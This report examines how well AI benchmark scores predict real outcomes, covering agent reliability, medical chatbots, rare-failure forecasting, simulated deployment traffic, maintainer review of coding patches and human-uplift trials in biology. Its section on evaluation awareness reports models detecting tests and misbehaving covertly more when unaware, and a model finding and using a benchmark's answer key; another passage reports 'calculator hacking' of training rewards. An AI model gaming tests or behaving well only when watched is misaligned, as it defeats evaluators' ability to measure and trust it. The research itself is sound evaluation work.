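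Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by repeating each task and calculating

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.36.

Researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that earlier reviewers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

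Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, they had become no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, which an agent must do if a company wants it to hand doubtful cases to a person.

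Two benchmarks with one harness each can't represent all agent work. Rabanser and colleagues also removed the deliberate randomness from models' answers where the settings allowed, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

Consistency matters more when no one checks an agent's work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for a user who reviews its output but not for running unattended. A validity range for an agent should therefore specify whether a person reviews each action before it takes effect.

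### Medical advice to real users

Users can also make a system's results worse. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people using a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Some users left out important information or did not follow good advice, and some models misinterpreted what users wrote.

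In another study, by Draelos and colleagues (2026), physicians judged 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, meaning that someone who acted on them could come to harm. Draelos and colleagues were looking for failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often patients get unsafe advice in routine use. But they show that a model with medical knowledge can still give such advice.

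The study with 1,298 participants is the better guide to deployment because it measured what people concluded after using the model. A high score on medical exam questions is evidence that a model can answer complete, well-written questions, but it doesn't support the claim that patients with a chatbot will understand their condition better than patients without one. That claim was false for the models and scenarios in the study.

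### Failures too rare to see in a test

Deployment also differs from testing in scale. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 independent tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The evaluator will probably see none, but a million uses will produce about 100.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% interval. A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble the deployment, because polite questions show little about how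 often the model fails when users try to break its safeguards.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful answer, which gives more information per test than recording whether it did. They can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they can measure even a one-in-a-million chance without running the query a million times.

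They then look at the most dangerous queries. Let p(n) be the probability of harm that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

−ln p(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

so each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same amount. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two continue the pattern.

| Most dangerous query in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
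|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

None of the 1,000 test queries looks alarming, but a deployment with 100,000 such queries would probably include a query that produces a harmful answer in about one of every 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues estimate c and k from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

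The method was tested on requests, generated by another model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tried. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

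The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to investigate further, but should be wary of treating a low forecast as proof of safety.

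The 90,000 "deployment" queries also came from the same generator as the 900 test queries. The method extrapolates to more queries of the same kind and does not account for users who ask something different or change their approach after a refusal.

Later tests share this limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a similar approach, randomly assigning 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to evaluation and 70% to a simulated deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, a much easier extrapolation than the hundredfold one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extended the forecasts to agents, but it also split one collection of tasks at random.

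Other researchers are trying to estimate each probability with fewer samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that mixes the model with a second one and extrapolates from the mixtures, using a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. A commenter objected that the method can be inaccurate when the two models misbehave in different ways. For example, if the first model usually calls people "buffoon" and the second usually calls them "numbskull", the mixtures may give a false estimate of how often the first model insults people.

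### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model responds to a test query as it would to the same query from a user. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) collects several measurements that AI companies published in 2026. Anthropic used a tool for interpreting its models' internal states and found signs of evaluation awareness on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of a destructive coding test, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models mention their suspicions less often than they show these internal signs. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned them in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, so an evaluator who only reads what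 a model writes will probably miss many cases.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning.

The effect grows with the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, recognises 16% of them and always behaves well in those. Its rate on the tests it doesn't recognise is 5/0.84, or about 6%, and the difference would rarely change a decision. If it recognised 80% of the tests, its rate on the rest would be 25%. The calculation assumes that the tool detects every case of recognition and that the recognised tests would be no more likely than the others to elicit misbehaviour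 if the model didn't recognise them, but either assumption could be wrong.

Evaluation awareness can also raise a score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. Such a score overstates how well the model would research a question without an answer key.

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim by how well they hold when a model may know it is being tested. If a model completes a hacking task in a test, the claim that it can complete the task under those conditions holds whatever the model believed. A claim about how often it misbehaves is weaker, because the rate may differ in deployment. Claims that a model stays below a limit for deception or hidden ability are the weakest, because a model that recognises the test could suppress the behaviour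 being measured. The evaluator has to compare the test with tasks that look like ordinary use, since averaging more runs of the same test doesn't fix this problem.

### Tests built from real traffic

The most direct way to get such tasks is to take them from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After its release, the researchers apply the same checks to its real conversations.

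One study compared forecasts with outcomes for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, although the method included an update made after that model's release. The forecasts for the other models were retrospective.

For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Models also showed about as much evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and much less than in traditional tests.

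Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and many rates barely change between models. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate overall. The simulation had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average error was not lower. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore mainly useful for warning of changes, which matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model.

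The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training rewards that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

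The mix of tasks, which sets the weights in the average, had stayed fairly stable, but the model behaved differently on the same tasks. For these models at least, reweighting alone would not have corrected the worst errors.

The study leaves out business customers, API users, and conversations with attached files. The same automated checker judged the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison would not reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the checker always misses. Outsiders can't normally repeat the work with OpenAI's data, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

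Simulated traffic doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour, by the rule of three.

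Smaller simulations can still catch ordinary faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes to run. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they affected customers. Even if all 100 conversations in a batch succeed, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Nubank also uses stand-ins for tools that would change an account, so the simulations don't test for delays and errors in the real banking systems. The bank uses the simulations to decide which versions are worth trying, but bases release decisions on results with live customers.

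Both companies' checks also depend on faults being visible in the conversation. A checker can often recognise a prohibited answer or a failed tool call from the transcript, but the transcript usually doesn't show whether the code a model wrote still worked a week later or whether a colleague had to rewrite it.

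## Checking coding results against observed work

To find out whether a model's code was useful, evaluators have to look at what people did with it, including whether a maintainer accepted it, how long the job took, and whether the team released anything. Most checks of this kind come from software, because programmers finish changes every day and their projects keep dated records of each change, review and release.

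### How to check a score against an outcome

The evaluator first chooses the criterion, which should be the outcome that readers of the score care about. The easiest outcome to collect may be a poor substitute. For example, public records show whether a project merged a pull request (accepted a proposed change into its code), but a merge alone doesn't show that anyone judged the code to be good. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

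The evaluator then observes the criterion for the same systems and, if possible, on the same tasks that produced the score. If a model scores 60% on one set of issues and maintainers accept 40% of its patches on another, the second set may simply be harder. The judges shouldn't know who wrote each patch, because their opinion of AI could affect their verdicts. They will also be inconsistent, so the evaluator mixes in work known to be acceptable and counts how often they reject it.

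Comparing coding scores with outcomes in observed work gives estimates of the average gap between the two and of how that gap changes from older models to newer ones. The second estimate is needed to tell whether the gap will be the same for the next model.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a check of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from existing runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

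METR placed each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub as they normally would, then accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model, though they could have guessed from the style or recognised an old patch. They had no automatic checks to run, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

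The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. METR checked 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's later audits suggest that such wrong rejections may be more common.

To measure the maintainers' own noise, METR included 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the same repairs as about 90% of the way to an acceptable change on average, so many rejections probably concerned details on which maintainers differ. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

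normalised acceptance = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 0.34/0.68 = 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment because all the human repairs pass the tests.

This calculation treats every rejection of a human repair as a mistake and assumes that maintainers make the same mistake equally often with good AI patches. It also assumes that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share q of good ones would satisfy

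0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34

and q would be 41% instead of 50%.

Across the five models, normalised acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7). Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average automatic score of about 58%, with about 23% of patches accepted before normalisation and 33% after.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68%, comes from 47 repairs, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way. This margin alone would allow a gap of 16 to 30 points. The evidence for a gap is strong, but the size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests.

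Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but didn't fix the issue, or broke other code. METR also converted the automatic test results and the maintainers' verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the verdicts, though the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for either figure to be precise.

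The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. In the table, the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| All except GPT-5's | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 ± 5.2 | 23.7 ± 10.5 |

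METR explicitly does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review, since better prompting might fix many of the problems. It also does not claim that its comparison of models and people is fair, because each model had one attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR accepts that benchmarks are informative and that people can use them to compare models.

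### Why 24 points is not a standard discount

In METR's data, average normalised acceptance was 24 points below the average automatic score, or about 58% of it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%. Subtracting 24 points from that score gives a predicted acceptance of 57%, while multiplying it by 0.58 gives 47%. Both rules fit METR's averages equally well, so the data don't justify using subtraction rather than multiplication.

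The gap also varied between models. It averaged 20.6 points for the four Claude models and 24.2 for all five models, so if METR weighted the models equally, GPT-5's gap was about 39 points. On that estimate, a buyer who subtracted the 24-point average from GPT-5's score would still have a figure about 15 points too high. METR also found that GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality than the Claude models' code.

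A model's release date also matters. If the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, a model released a year after the middle of METR's sample would have a gap of about 34 points. The 95% interval for the growth rate is about −1 to 20 points a year, so even with steady growth, the gap could be anywhere from 23 to 45 points.

The gap may not be steady. It would narrow if companies trained models to write code that reviewers like, and memorisation could narrow it too. A model that reproduces the original repair submits a patch that the project has already accepted, and OpenAI found that leading models have memorised some of these repairs.

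The only reliable way to measure the new model's gap is to have maintainers review its patches. With the same 95 issues and an acceptance rate near 40%, the margin of error on its normalised acceptance rate would be about 15 percentage points either way, before accounting for uncertainty in the human baseline.

### Trials that measured developers' time

A developer may save an hour with a patch that a maintainer would reject, or spend longer checking an acceptable patch than writing it would have taken. Becker, Rush and colleagues therefore measured working time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, included 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

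The developers listed real issues that they planned to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their time on each issue, including any revisions after review. The researchers calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

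Over 246 issues averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so a fairly high score was compatible with a slowdown for these developers.

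The result applied to a narrow range of settings even in 2025. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their code and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines. They warned that developers on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well work faster with AI. The tools are now old, so the trial no longer shows how current models affect developers.

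METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because the most enthusiastic users of AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took.

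A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves 80% of the time on 30 of them and 5% on the other 70, for an overall saving of 27.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks with the larger saving, the trial finds a saving of only about 14%.

Giving everyone the same task removes this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task and can't show how either model compares with working without AI.

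METR has also tried cheaper measures, including a survey published in May (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives tentative reasons to think such estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

In another analysis, METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent to estimate that the agent had cut the time for those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the benefit. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so a tenfold saving on those tasks doesn't make anyone ten times as productive.

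### More code and few extra releases

Other studies measure output instead of time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

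He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Other statistical methods put the average increase after adoption at between 14% and 42%, and the lowest of these estimates are not clearly different from zero. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

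The pull requests were larger than before, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. But reviewers had twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. A merge in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of quality than a merge in 2024, even though the company counted both the same way. He et al. have no data on releases or on what the extra code achieved.

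*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release of finished software. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a developer in the same year might be using AI without leaving any public trace. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

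| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The commonly cited increases of 180% in commits and 30% in releases don't cover the same tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone. The 30% combines a 10% increase from autocomplete with a 20% increase from agents that work alongside a developer (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). For those same two tools, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

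Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The study does not establish whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. It also excludes software that companies write for internal use.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. In a simple model with one such stage, if code-writing accounts for a share s of costs and the elasticity is σ, even unlimited free code can raise output by a factor of at most

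(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at one half and σ at 0.25, this is 2^(1/3), or a gain of about 26%.

Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, and conclude that code review has become a bottleneck. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after firms adopted agents, but the rate at which firms completed whole features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The rise in code is much smaller than the one Demirer and colleagues found, probably in part because a firm's total includes developers who rarely use the tools.

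These studies measured productivity differently, so their results need not conflict. Becker and colleagues measured time spent on issues chosen in advance, He and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases. Three earlier randomised trials, described in Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), counted completed tasks. They found a 26% increase among 4,867 developers with an autocomplete assistant.

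All of these can be true at once. A developer who starts three agents in parallel may spend longer on each issue and still submit more pull requests in a week. If the team's reviewers can check only ten a week, the extra ones wait and the team releases no more than before. The studies also cover different tools and developers of varying experience, so their results could differ even on the same criterion.

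### Few models and a narrow range of scores

To test whether benchmark scores predict an outcome in general, a researcher would correlate the two across models. Each model then counts as one data point, so METR's 296 patches provide only five. Suppose the correlation r between scores and acceptance is 0.8. The usual method transforms it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With five models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99. With 30, it runs from 0.62 to 0.90. Reviewing more patches from the same five models would make each point more accurate but would add no points.

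METR's estimate of the gap's growth has the same weakness. Its intervals don't account for the chance that a different selection of five models would have shown a different trend. When METR kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, which excluded only GPT-5, the estimated growth fell by more than half. Four of the five models also come from one company, so they are less informative than five unrelated models would be.

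Researchers who compare only the best models meet another problem, restriction of range. Suppose that benchmark scores across all models have a standard deviation of 20 points, that each extra point goes with 0.6 extra points of acceptance, and that other influences scatter acceptance with a standard deviation of 9 points. The correlation is

(0.6 × 20) / √((0.6 × 20)² + 9²) = 12/15 = 0.8

Among the leading models, the scores might have a standard deviation of only 5 points. The correlation is then

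(0.6 × 5) / √((0.6 × 5)² + 9²) = 3/9.5 ≈ 0.32

An extra point on the benchmark still predicts the same increase in accepted code, but the leading models differ too little for that effect to stand out from the scatter. The 0.32 figure matters to a buyer choosing among them, because the scores will help little with that choice. It doesn't show that the benchmark is only weakly related to accepted code in general.

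If researchers know the spread of scores across all models, they can correct the correlation for restricted range. The correction assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout, which is doubtful once the best models score close to the maximum.

### Whether the tests or the users are at fault

Some of these gaps may exist because people have not yet learned to get the best out of the models. If so, the tests measure ability well enough, and acceptance and releases will catch up. METR's caution about prompting supports this explanation, as does the experience of the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers there produced 1.51 times their earlier output three months after they began using AI, and 1.99 times after nine months. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is a much shorter period.

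Better prompting can't explain all of METR's gap, because a test that passes a patch which doesn't fix the issue is too lenient however the evaluator prompted the model. The code itself may also slow down its users. Infobae reports that the share of pull requests reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled in Chen and Stratton's firms, which is hard to explain by slow adoption alone.

The disagreement matters little to someone who wants to know what a team with its present habits will get from a model next month. Whichever side is right, a score that hasn't been checked against outcomes overstates that benefit. The disagreement matters more to forecasters and safety officials, who need to know what more skilled users could do with the same model.

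An experiment could test whether the gap between the automatic score and maintainers' acceptance comes from poor elicitation or lenient tests. Evaluators would rerun the same models on METR's issues, giving them the project's style rules, its automatic checks and one round of reviewers' comments. Blinded maintainers would then judge the old and new patches together. If normalised acceptance rose almost to the automatic score, poor elicitation would explain most of the gap. If maintainers still rejected many test-passing patches for failing to fix the issue, the tests would be too lenient.

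Slow adoption is harder to isolate, because models improve while people learn to use them. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after three model releases. But each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, so they could not tell how much of any jump was due to the new model. They also tested a date in August 2025, a month they treated as having no launch, and found an equally large jump. That comparison is weak, because Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both came out that month. A cleaner trial would keep the model fixed for a year and give randomly chosen teams extra reviewers. If only those teams released more software, review capacity would be the constraint, but if all the teams gradually released more, learning would be the more likely explanation.

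## Checking biology results with trials of human uplift

Evaluators who want to check a biology score have to run their own trials, because nobody records what beginners achieve when they use AI to work with viruses in the way that software projects record what happens to each piece of code. Evaluators recruit people, give some of them AI, set everyone the same task and count the successes. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet.

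### What a test of the model leaves out

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a model-only test in November 2026, with 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw data from routine laboratory experiments. A high score is evidence that the model interprets such data well, but it doesn't show that a beginner using the model could complete an experiment, because the beginner also has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

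*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a problem that came up while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US were preparing a small trial with a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. The model kept telling beginners to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced technician would have ignored the advice, but it confused the beginners a lot.

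The trial used a different version of ChatGPT. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed a three-day laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, its users would still have at least three of the four successes 26% of the time by chance.

Uplift also depends on what people could do without AI. If 30% of beginners succeed with a model, its uplift is large when 5% succeed without it and small when 25% do. The model's own score would be the same in both cases.

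### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers usually report one of two ratios:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If AI raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the risk ratio is 1.6, but the odds ratio is 4 because the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1. Someone who read that 4 as "four times as many people succeed" would badly overestimate the effect. The two ratios nearly agree when success is rare. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% gives a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02.

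The difference, p₁ − p₀, is often more useful than either ratio, because it shows how many more people out of every hundred succeed. Going from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds 40.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

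The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the other group from using AI tools. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave participants goals and safety training, but no instructions on how to reach the goals.

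The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The success rates in the table come partly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's shorter account of the trial.

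| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells (p = 0.059), where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended almost every session, the gap on that task was 17 points (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this is only weak evidence that AI helped.

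There were more signs of an effect on partial progress. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This count exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches the eighth step of a task has also passed the first seven. A statistical model of how far each person got avoids that problem and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

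After the trial, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools results from all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates draw partly on results from the easier tasks, so they assume that AI's effects on different tasks are related.

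### What the trial could detect

The raw risk ratio for the core sequence is 5.2/6.6, or 0.79, but it depends on very few people. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives

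n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and reduces the requirement to about 250 per group. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

The trial was planned using pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that 21.6-point gap. But success turned out to be rare in the trial, so the gap to detect was much smaller. Because the formula for the required sample size divides by the square of the gap, the trial was far too small.

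The 95% interval for the raw risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The result is compatible with AI doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters, so the trial is too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help beginners.

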